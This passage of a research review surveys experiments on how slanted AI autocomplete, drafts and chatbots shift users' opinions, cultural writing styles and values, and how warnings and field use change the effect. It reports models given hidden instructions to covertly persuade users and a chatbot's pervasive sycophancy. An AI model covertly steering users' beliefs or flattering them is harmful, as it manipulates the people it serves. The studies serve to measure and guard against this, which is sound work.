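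None of these remedies requires people to stop writing about dangerous AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made this point in a reply to Alex Turner because he expected others to use the hypothesis to dismiss warnings about AI. Turner agreed and added a note to his essay asking readers to intervene in AI training rather than in human conversations. He also doubted that self-censorship would make a difference among the trillions of other tokens in a training set.

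## Experiments on people who write with AI suggestions

Many email programs, word processors and web browsers now offer to finish people's sentences. A few grey words appear after the cursor, and pressing the tab key adds them to the text. If those words favour one side of a question, the writer may state a view that came from the language model.

People who accept an AI suggestion put it into their own text, whereas people who read an editorial know it is someone else's opinion. Older psychology research found that changing what people write can change what they think. Dolan (2026) lists some possible reasons in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. People may adjust an opinion to avoid contradicting what they just wrote, or they may infer what they think from what they wrote, as an outsider would. The suggested arguments may also come to mind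 more easily afterwards.

AI suggestions can change what people write without changing what they believe. An employee who accepts a stock phrase in an email, for example, may soon forget it. Both kinds of change count as transmission, but a change in the text is weak evidence of a change in belief, because accepting suggestions almost always alters the text somewhat. To detect a change in belief, researchers have to ask people for their views when they are no longer seeing suggestions.

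### An assistant with an opinion about social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, measured both kinds of change. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit discussion post about whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

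The researchers had to repeat the instruction to favor one side just before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise GPT-3's suggestions agreed with writers who argued strongly for the other side. An ordinary assistant gets no such reminder, so its suggestions may oppose a writer's views less.

A separate group of 500 people then judged the opinion in each sentence. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and that it is bad in 38%. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's view. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), the average text moved 0.29 towards that view, or half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5).

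In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants who had used the positive assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the positive assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves a typical person from the middle of the unaided group to about its 58th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 to about its 69th. Measured by effect size, beliefs shifted less than half as far as the texts did. This comparison is rough because the text score averages several sentences, while the survey score comes from one question.

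The change in the texts was partly due to haste. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but still 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and only 11.5% of sentences consisted entirely of GPT-3's suggestions.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions before the task because they feared that stating a position would make people stick to it. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison of the groups, but it can't show which people changed their minds. Many people also have no firm position on the topic, and 86% of the full sentences that GPT-3 suggested argued for its assigned side. The experiment therefore shows what a strongly slanted assistant can do, but it provides much less evidence about ordinary assistants.

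### Reading the arguments in a list

Two later experiments from the same group, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman of Cornell University, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about whether education should use standardised tests. Some wrote unaided, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. Others read a list of the model's arguments first, then wrote without suggestions.

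On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote unaided. This difference is the same as if nearly half of them had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes.

According to Dolan, the suggestions had a stronger effect than reading the list. If people had changed their minds only because they learned new arguments, the two should have worked equally well, so something about writing alongside the model must have added to the effect. The comparison can't show what that was, but one possible reason is that suggestions keep arriving while a person is looking for the next sentence, whereas people can skim a list and forget it.

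Seeing the suggestions seems to be enough to shift people's opinions. About 30% of those who saw suggestions used none of them, yet their opinions also shifted. These people selected themselves, which could distort the result, but probably by making the shift look smaller. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started out further from the view the suggestions favored.

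The second experiment added the missing measure of earlier opinions by having its 1,097 participants state their views weeks beforehand. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw the suggestions shifted their views in the direction of the suggestions, while unaided writers' views did not shift. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend on one topic or one political direction.

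Few people noticed the slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". That figure is probably inflated, because the wording gave people who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided no good way to say so. Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking, which is harder to dismiss.

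The researchers warned some participants about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in opinions. Yet in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who had heard that a chatbot was biased rated it as less persuasive. Perhaps a warning works better when people have an opponent to argue with, since someone finishing their own sentence may not feel that anyone is trying to persuade them.

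Naaman told Science News that swaying 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. That many votes may decide a close race, but the experiments did not test whether the shifts in opinion would last until polling day or affect how people vote.

### How ideas get into sentences that people write themselves

A suggestion that a writer rejects can still change what they write next. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while showing them a replay of their own writing session with a slanted AI assistant. Many said that when a suggestion appeared, they stopped planning their own sentence and considered whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted several criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Another disliked how optimistic the suggestions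 were and spent part of the essay arguing against that optimism, so the suggestions still determined the subject of that part.

Bhat and colleagues also reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or online bullying, the odds that the topic appeared in their essay were about 4 times as high, and the odds that they wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. Some of this association must come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the model continued whatever they had begun. Someone already writing about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the positive one wrote more about staying in touch across the world.

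This could explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted no suggestions. They may still have thought and written about the topics the model suggested, and because they wrote every word themselves, they had no reason to suspect an outside influence. On average, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5% sooner, which suggests that they spent much of the time they saved on reading suggestions.

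AI suggestions can also affect people's decisions. University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid, and liked* describes an experiment in which people evaluated a "Jennifer" and a "John" using writing suggestions. With neutral suggestions, or ones that stressed warmth, they offered Jennifer a lower salary than John. With suggestions that stressed analytical skill and confidence, the gap largely disappeared. So slanted suggestions can also counteract a writer's existing prejudice.

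### Indian and American writers with an ordinary model

In the experiments on political and social issues, the researchers chose the slant of the AI's suggestions. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, instead told GPT-4o only to offer short continuations on the essay topic. Their experiment is therefore the closest test of whether an ordinary model passes on a culture's habits.

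Sixty Indians and 58 Americans each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth asked their boss for two weeks' leave. GPT-4o gave suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random. Before Indian participants had typed enough to influence it, the first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

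The researchers compared the writing in several ways:

- They turned each text into an embedding and measured how similar the Indian and American texts on the same topic were. The average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them.
- They trained a simple program to tell from the embedding whether an Indian or an American had written a text. Its accuracy was 90.6% for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails alone, it fell from 82.9% to 60%, when always guessing the larger group would have scored about 55%.
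- They divided the number of different words in each text by the total number of words. Unaided Indian writers used a less varied vocabulary than unaided Americans, and with suggestions that difference disappeared.

Better grammar doesn't explain the convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. Text length could also affect the result, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) implies, but the effect is probably small here because the texts in all four groups were about equally long.

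Agarwal and colleagues tested which group's writing had shifted by comparing assisted texts from each country with unaided texts from the other. Suggestions made Indian texts more like unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22), and made American texts more like unaided Indian writing by about half as much (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the paper overstates statistical significance because its main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of texts as independent when they came from 118 people.

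A Western lean in the model is also only one possible reason for the difference between the two effects. Indian participants took more of their text from GPT-4o, and heavier use alone would move their writing further. Agarwal and colleagues reply that this reliance is itself a cultural difference and part of how the harm happens. That is a fair point about the consequences, but it doesn't establish how much of the shift comes from the model's Western lean.

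One person writing without AI suggestions described chicken biryani made in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. An assisted writer praised biryani for its "rich flavors and spices". Unaided essays about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones had more about gifts and family gatherings. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples can't show how common it was.

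There is little evidence that people changed what they wrote about. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without them. Christmas was the favourite festival of 13.9% of the Indians with suggestions and 12.5% of those without. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without. With groups this small, all of these differences could be due to chance.

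The paper's other main claim is that the suggestions made Americans more efficient than they made Indians. The times don't support it:

| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text, unaided | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text, with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the assisted text that came from GPT-4o | 53% | 42% |

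If anything, the Indian participants saved more time, though the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.34). The claim depends on a different measure, a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted. If two people both write 30 words a minute, and one accepts three suggestions and the other six, the first scores 10 and the second 5. The measure therefore largely reflects the finding that Indians accepted more suggestions.

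The experiment also didn't test whether anyone's values changed. Participants filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values after writing, but Agarwal and colleagues used it to confirm that values differed between the two countries. Comparing the answers of Indians who had seen suggestions with those of Indians who hadn't would have been a first test of whether beliefs changed, although with 60 people it could have detected only a large effect. The experiment is therefore modest evidence that an ordinary model changes how people from another culture write, but it doesn't show whether their beliefs change.

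### Newer models and Japanese emails

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same writing tasks for 149 Indians and Americans. Indians again relied more on the suggestions. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, taken from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from the World Values Survey. Seeing the chart reduced the share of text that people took from the AI by 20% on average.

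This result does not necessarily conflict with the failed warnings about political slant, because Gao and colleagues measured how much AI text people used, while the earlier experiment measured their opinions. Most of the suggestions were also neutral on the values in the chart, so people probably became warier of the assistant in general rather than rejecting only the suggestions that clashed with their own values.

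*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test with current models. In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could start from a complete draft by GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. One draft was fairly direct, and the other was full of apologies and polite requests.

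The researchers counted indirect and deferential expressions per 100 words. Unaided Japanese emails contained more of them than unaided American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese score by 3.70, and the deferential draft raised the American score by 4.90. Drafts closer to each group's own habits changed the scores by only about 0.2 to 0.5. So a draft from a different tradition can make Americans lose their usual style too.

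Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts have more influence when they clash with the writer's culture, but the same pattern could appear simply because people keep most of any draft they are given. On average, at least 87% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. If people keep nearly all of a draft, their style changes by roughly the gap between the draft and their usual writing, which is larger for an unfamiliar style. The Japanese participants actually kept slightly less of the unfamiliar draft than of the familiar one (87% against 90%).

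The experiment also exaggerates what most Japanese users would encounter. The researchers selected the drafts that differed most in style. Japanese prompts produced more deferential expressions than English ones (10.48 per 100 words, against 7.75), so someone who asks in Japanese will usually get something closer to Japanese custom. Participants also weren't sending real emails, and a person writing to a real boss might edit more carefully.

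### How long the effects last

None of these experiments checked whether people's opinions or unaided writing were still different weeks later. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants' opinions was probably temporary. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), which studied conversations with chatbots, also describes the shift in people's value priorities as temporary. Daily use could have a larger effect than a single session, as Jakesch and colleagues suggested, but repetition doesn't always increase the effect, since eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot hardly changed people's views on economic policy.

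An assistant can spread a model's style through text even if it has no lasting effect on the writer. If an Indian office worker uses the same assistant for every email, each email can move towards the model's style while the worker's own habits and values stay the same. Colleagues who read those emails may come to regard that style as normal.

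## Experiments on people who read or talk with chatbots

Many people use a chatbot only to look something up or talk something over, without putting any of its words into their own writing. A slanted answer can still affect them through what it emphasises or leaves out. The experiments on this kind of use differ mainly in how deliberately the researchers slanted the chatbot. In a few, they gave it no instructions to favour a side, but in most they told it to play a political role or to change people's minds. The experiments cover history, politics and morals, but none has tested attitudes to AI.

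### Two accounts of the same strike

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested the least deliberate slant of these experiments. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of February 1919, when 65,000 people stopped work, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies. Both accounts came from Wikipedia, from GPT-4o in its default state, or from GPT-4o with a liberal or conservative slant. The researchers told the default model only to write as a historian and teacher. To slant it, they first gave it a list of political survey questions with consistently liberal or conservative answers. All the accounts were factually accurate.

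After each account, readers gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether teaching should promote social justice. The scale ran from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Source of the accounts | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in points | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
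| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The 0.10-point difference is equivalent to one GPT-4o reader in ten answering one step more liberally than they would have after reading Wikipedia, with the other nine answering the same. It amounts to 0.14 standard deviations, which makes a typical GPT-4o reader more liberal than about 56% of the Wikipedia group. Shu and colleagues describe this as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one. That overstates the change, since both averages, 3.47 and 3.57, are about halfway between the two.

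The result is also fragile, because the default accounts made no significant difference among liberal, moderate or conservative readers when the researchers looked at each group separately. A further analysis gave moderate support to there being no effect at all. Either the effect was too small to detect in each group or the overall result was partly luck. The deliberately liberal accounts had about twice the effect, and it was detectable in all three groups.

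### Is Wikipedia a fair baseline?

In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) say they chose Wikipedia because people would probably read it if they didn't ask a chatbot. It was Google's top result for the strike and its second for the protests. The researchers don't consider Wikipedia unbiased, and they don't think any source could be.

This makes Wikipedia a good baseline for measuring what happens when people switch from an encyclopaedia to a chatbot, but a poor one for deciding which of the two is slanted. If Wikipedia's article on the strike leaned slightly to the right, readers of a perfectly balanced summary would also have ended up more liberal than readers of the article. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o moved people left or Wikipedia moved them right. We also can't learn anything about amplification from the comparison,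 because Wikipedia is only one of the many sources from which GPT-4o learned about strikes.

The AI summaries also had shorter sentences and were easier to read, and people remembered more of them. Readers of the default summaries scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on factual questions than readers of Wikipedia, over three times the effect on opinions. The slanted summaries had a similar advantage, and it persisted when readers knew that an AI had written the text. Someone who switches from Wikipedia to GPT-4o may learn more about the strike and become a little more sympathetic to strikers. The two effects could be connected, since a reader who remembers why the strikers acted may think better of them.

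The comparison between Wikipedia and the default model uses only one pair of texts for each event. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default accounts of many similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, had a liberal framing, but they did not test those accounts on readers.

### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

A conversation gives a model more chances to influence someone than a single page does. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. For some participants, the model had no instructions about which side to take. For others, it was asked to hold one of the two positions if that position was tenable, but it was not asked to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to the model. In all,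 616 people rated their opinion before and after, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far").

Compared with the control group, people who talked to the model when it had no assigned position moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When the model was instructed to hold that position, people moved 0.96 points towards it. When it was instructed to hold the opposite position, they moved only 0.38 points the other way. The 0.37 points is 3.7% of the full scale, while the 0.10 points in the history experiment is 2.5% of a shorter scale. These effects are small, but they are the best available estimates of how a model's own slant affects people's opinions.

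A balanced conversation can change someone's mind if it includes a good argument they hadn't heard, so a shift in opinion doesn't prove that the model was slanted. The evidence of a slant comes from how GPT-4o argued. When it had to maintain that feminism has gone too far, it hedged in 89% of conversations, compared with 66% or less otherwise. It also engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 82.7% when it defended the opposite position. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for "too far". Some people may also have given the more socially approved answer after the conversation without changing their minds.

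A second model that coded the transcripts found excessive agreement or softened disagreement in 98% of the conversations without an assigned position. This *sycophancy* had no detectable link with changes of opinion, but it made people feel that the chatbot agreed with them. People's sense that a chatbot shares their views is therefore a poor guide to whether it is changing those views.

### Partisan chatbots

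Fisher, Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington used a much stronger slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats type questions to GPT-3.5, without telling them that it might be biased. Some participants used a neutral version. For others, according to GeekWire, the researchers instructed the model to reply as a "radical left U.S. Democrat" or a "radical right U.S. Republican". They also gave it instructions about the particular topics.

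In one task, people learned about obscure policies such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the Lacey Act, a law on importing wildlife. Their opinions moved towards the chatbot's side, often regardless of their own party. For example, on policies that liberals usually support, the odds of a larger conservative shift were about four times as high with the conservative chatbot as with the neutral one, among both Democrats and Republicans.

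The liberal chatbot had no more effect on people's opinions of those policies than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one had already moved members of both parties to the left. GPT-4o's default summaries had a similar effect. The chatbot result is weaker evidence of a slant, because people knew little about these policies beforehand, and a plain explanation of multifamily housing may be enough to make it sound reasonable.

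In the other task, people acted as a city's mayor and divided a budget of $100 between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed their plan with the chatbot and could revise it. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot moved $8.40 from education and welfare to public safety and veterans. Republicans who talked to the liberal one moved the same amount in the opposite direction. These changes are substantial, but the money was imaginary. Also, 48% of participants asked the chatbot for its opinion, so some of the change is what we would expect when people take advice they asked for.

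### Did persuasion backfire?

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether appealing to people's values is enough to influence them. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with a chatbot that favoured a decrease, favoured an increase, or was neutral. Before and after the discussion, they rated their own preference from 1 (substantial decrease) to 8 (substantial increase).

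The instructions don't isolate the effect of values. Both slanted chatbots were told to "persuasively convince the user" and to appeal to fiscal conservatism, while the neutral one was told to avoid persuasion. The experiment is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about framing.

Preferences fell by 0.44 points with the "decrease" chatbot and by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the "increase" one. The 0.43-point difference between the "increase" and neutral chatbots was statistically significant, but the 0.19-point difference between the "decrease" and neutral ones was not.

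The paper also claims that the chatbots often backfired when they opposed a person's values. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the "decrease" chatbot, 12 ended up wanting more defence spending. But so did 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral one, so the attempt at persuasion accounts for perhaps three of the 12. Among liberals, 7 of 62 (11%) lowered their preference after talking to the "increase" chatbot, compared with 9 of 68 (13%) after the neutral one. Wise and colleagues count many more liberals as cases of backfire, but these people argued fiercely and kept the same rating. Some people evidently dislike being lectured by a chatbot (one told it, "make LOVE NOT War!"), but these results give little reason to think that the lecture itself drove them further away.

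More than a third of the 514 people who signed up are missing from the results because of connection errors, unfinished surveys or too few messages. If annoyed participants were the most likely to leave, the results understate resistance.

### When the model gives way

A user can also change what a chatbot says. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how the positions of both shifted. They had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS, and instructed GPT-4o to start from the opposite view to the participant's. One group debated with it for at least ten minutes, and another did the same with a version that was given their occupation, background and initial opinion. A control group only read a statement against their view.

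To find out where the model stood at the end, the researchers had it rate its own agreement with the proposal, based on the conversation so far. These are the average changes on a five-point scale:

| Group | Change in people's opinions | Change in the model's stated position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 0.75 | |
| Debated with the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with the personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

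The debates moved people barely more than the statement did, and the difference could easily be chance. The figures count movement in either direction, so they include people who became more certain of their original view. The model usually moved towards a neutral position. In the standard group, the gap between user and model shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71, mostly because the model moved. Participants noticed only part of this shift. Some could have concluded that an independent source had considered the question and come to agree with them.

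In these debates, GPT-4o abandoned a view that the researchers had just assigned it as a role. A slant from training may be more persistent when users argue back. The conversations about feminism suggest this, since people's views moved toward the model's even while its replies agreed with them. The debates also left the model's parameters unchanged, so it would start the next conversation as it had started this one.

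### Few experiments look beyond the same day

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment in this section that measured people's opinions again at a later date. In Hong Kong, 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions. Two weeks later, the researchers measured the opinions of 47 of the participants again.

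When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the comparison cases hardly changed.

The chatbot argued for leniency when the first rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below, so it always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way on a second attempt anyway, because some of them were extreme by chance. This drift could explain the apparently lasting effects, and it would hardly show in the comparison cases, which began at around 5.5. Teng and colleagues write that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every case would have been more convincing.

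Better evidence comes from a side test in Velez and Nikolovski's eight-week field experiment. Before the main part began, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, randomly assigned to be either favourable or balanced. The favourable chatbot moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations in a sample of 2,922. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.10, about 60% of the original. So a shift in opinion can last for some weeks, at least after a whole conversation on the subject.

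### Does a warning help?

Fisher and colleagues found that knowing about AI might offer some protection. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people changed their opinions less on one type of topic. Fisher told GeekWire that "AI education could be a robust way to mitigate these effects", but the correlation was weak and the group was small. About 54% of people who had a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and they were influenced no less than those who didn't.

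In September 2026, Reed Orchinik and David Rand published *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked about politics with a model instructed to change their view. Some first read a short warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong or one-sided, and may have been prompted to persuade or manipulate.

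The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%. Without it, people moved about 8 points towards the model's side on a scale from 0 to 100. The average reduction was only about 2 points, rather than half of 8, because the researchers averaged points and percentages separately across topics on which people moved by very different amounts. Telling people which side the model would argue for added no detectable protection. People's general trust in AI hardly changed.

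This is a good result for a few sentences of text, given that warnings failed in the autocomplete experiments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found some evidence that warned people resist by arguing back. They warned people that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the opposing party, and those who got the strongest warning wrote and argued more.

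Their experiment also shows that a warning that makes people doubt chatbots in general can make them less likely to accept true corrections. The 2,144 participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT had instructions to correct it truthfully. Agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale without a warning, but by only 0.86 with the strongest one, a 28% smaller drop. The share of people who gave up the belief entirely was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. Trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly.

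Training, like a warning, may help people resist persuasion. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a roughly 15-minute exercise in which people play a language model in training made them less susceptible to persuasion. The exercise also raised their ratings of their own AI literacy, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted, so it is unclear what people learned that helped them.

None of this shows that people can protect themselves from an unintended slant. Orchinik and Rand's warning was accurate because somebody had prompted the model to persuade. Nobody has done that for a default summary of the Seattle strike, so the reader has no persuader to argue with. A useful warning would have to tell people which way the model leans on the subject, and often nobody has measured this.

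### Why persuasion is a poor stand-in for slant

Experiments with persuasive chatbots are much more common than experiments with ordinary ones, but their results can't be converted at a fixed rate into the effect of an unintended slant, and they can't show which way an ordinary model would move people. Two experiments measured both effects in the same setting. In the history experiment, the default model's effect was about half that of the deliberately liberal one. In the conversations about feminism, the model had about two fifths as much effect with no assigned position as it did with instructions to hold the position it already favoured. Its effect with no assigned position was in the opposite direction to its effect with instructions to argue the other side.

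Persuasion and unintended slant also affect a population differently. In most of the persuasion experiments, the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, which pulls people on both sides towards the middle, whereas an unintended slant pushes everyone the same way. Suppose half the people in a town score 2 on some question and half score 4. A persuader who moves everyone 0.2 towards the other side leaves them at 2.2 and 3.8, and the average stays at 3. A model with a constant slant of 0.2 leaves them at 2.2 and 4.2, so they disagree as much as before but the average rises to 3.2. The average shift in the chatbot's direction is 0.2 in both cases.

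Persuasion experiments could also understate the problem, because they test attempts to change one opinion in one conversation. A slant from training may affect answers about strikes, marriage, school and God, for every user, until the developer releases a new model. No experiment has measured the combined effect of such a slant.

### Why nobody can multiply by the number of users

The field experiment by Velez and Nikolovski measured the laboratory effect and the everyday effect of a chatbot in the same group of people. It shows how misleading it can be to estimate a chatbot's political influence by multiplying its laboratory effect by its number of users. For example, if a conversation changed 21 votes in every 100 on some proposal and 10 million voters used the chatbot, this method would imply that the company behind it controls 2.1 million votes.

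For eight weeks, a chatbot with a hidden instruction argued against users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. At the end of the eight weeks, other participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same subject, which moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points on that proposal.

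The effect was small partly because people rarely talked about anything relevant. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to prompt it. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If each of those conversations had worked as well as the open one, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, but the actual effect was less than a fifth of that.

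The hidden arguments were also weaker when they did reach someone. The sentences that named the policy had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The delay probably mattered too, because many people had encountered the arguments weeks before the final survey. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions didn't change any more than the others' did.

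Experiments randomly assign some conservatives to a liberal chatbot and some liberals to a conservative one, but in ordinary life, people who can choose often prefer a chatbot that shares their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), 88.8% of liberals picked a left-leaning chatbot over a right-leaning one, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. These people will rarely see the kind of opposing arguments that moved people in the Washington experiment, though their existing views may harden. People who don't ask a chatbot also read something else, which has its own slant, so the chatbot's effect is only the difference between the two.

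The field experiment doesn't show that an unintended slant is harmless. Its chatbot had to wait until a basic income was relevant to the conversation, because raising the subject abruptly would have revealed its purpose. An ordinary model's slant can appear whenever a user asks a relevant question. How often that happens depends on the subject. Velez and Nikolovski cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when elections and voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and politics, policy and social issues more broadly in about 5.75%. Questions about work, family and health, which can also involve values, may well be more frequent. Multiplying the result of a political experiment by the number of users could therefore greatly exaggerate a chatbot's effect on an election, and it wouldn't measure the chatbot's effect on how people think they should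 live.

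## Retelling chains and observations of chatbots in use

People often reuse a chatbot's answer outside the conversation it came from. For example, someone pastes it into a report, a colleague has another chatbot summarise the report, and the summary ends up on a website that a later model may learn from. A slant too small to notice in one answer could grow or fade over successive retellings. Researchers have studied this by having models retell texts under controlled conditions and by examining real conversations.

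### Which details survive a retelling

Psychologists study retelling with a *transmission chain*, a laboratory version of the game of telephone. The first participant reads a story and retells it, the second sees only that retelling, and so on. Because researchers have the original story, they can count which details survive. They can also measure amplification directly, but only relative to that story, not to a model's training text.

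In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) used the January 2023 version of ChatGPT as the participant. They took texts from five earlier experiments with people, asked ChatGPT to shorten each one, and then had it shorten its own summary. Each chain had three steps, and they ran five chains per experiment.

ChatGPT favoured the same kinds of content as people had. By the researchers' estimates, it kept details that fit gender stereotypes about 6 percentage points more often than details that contradicted them. The advantage was 12 points for negative events over positive ones, 32 for social information over other information, and 52 for warnings of danger over other statements. It also interpreted most ambiguous details negatively. An example of an ambiguous detail is a man taking an old woman's bag, either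 to help her or to rob her.

Even the 6-point difference raises the share of stereotyped details in a story. Suppose a story has ten stereotyped details and ten that go against the stereotype, and a summary keeps 30% of the stereotyped details and 24% of the others. On average, the summary has 3 stereotyped details and 2.4 others, so the stereotyped share rises from 50% to about 56%.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield infer that ChatGPT learned these preferences from training text full of the kinds of content people like to pass on. This is plausible, but a good summary would keep much of the same material anyway. The warnings came from a consumer report written for a friend who wanted running shoes, and he would care more about sprained ankles than about how the fabric smells. A student's affair with a professor also matters more to a plot than the weather does. The stereotype result is harder to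 explain this way, but it was also the smallest.

Most of the change happened at the first step, and the summaries hardly changed after that. So a single request for a summary was enough to produce the effect.

### Cultural attractors

Longer chains can show whether different starting texts end up alike. Some theorists of cultural evolution use the term *cultural attractor* for a form that retellings tend to drift towards from many starting points. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) looked for attractors in chains of 50 steps, using six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and 20 texts written by people. Every model in a chain received the same one of three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

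The researchers measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each measure, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

final score = *I* + *s* × starting score

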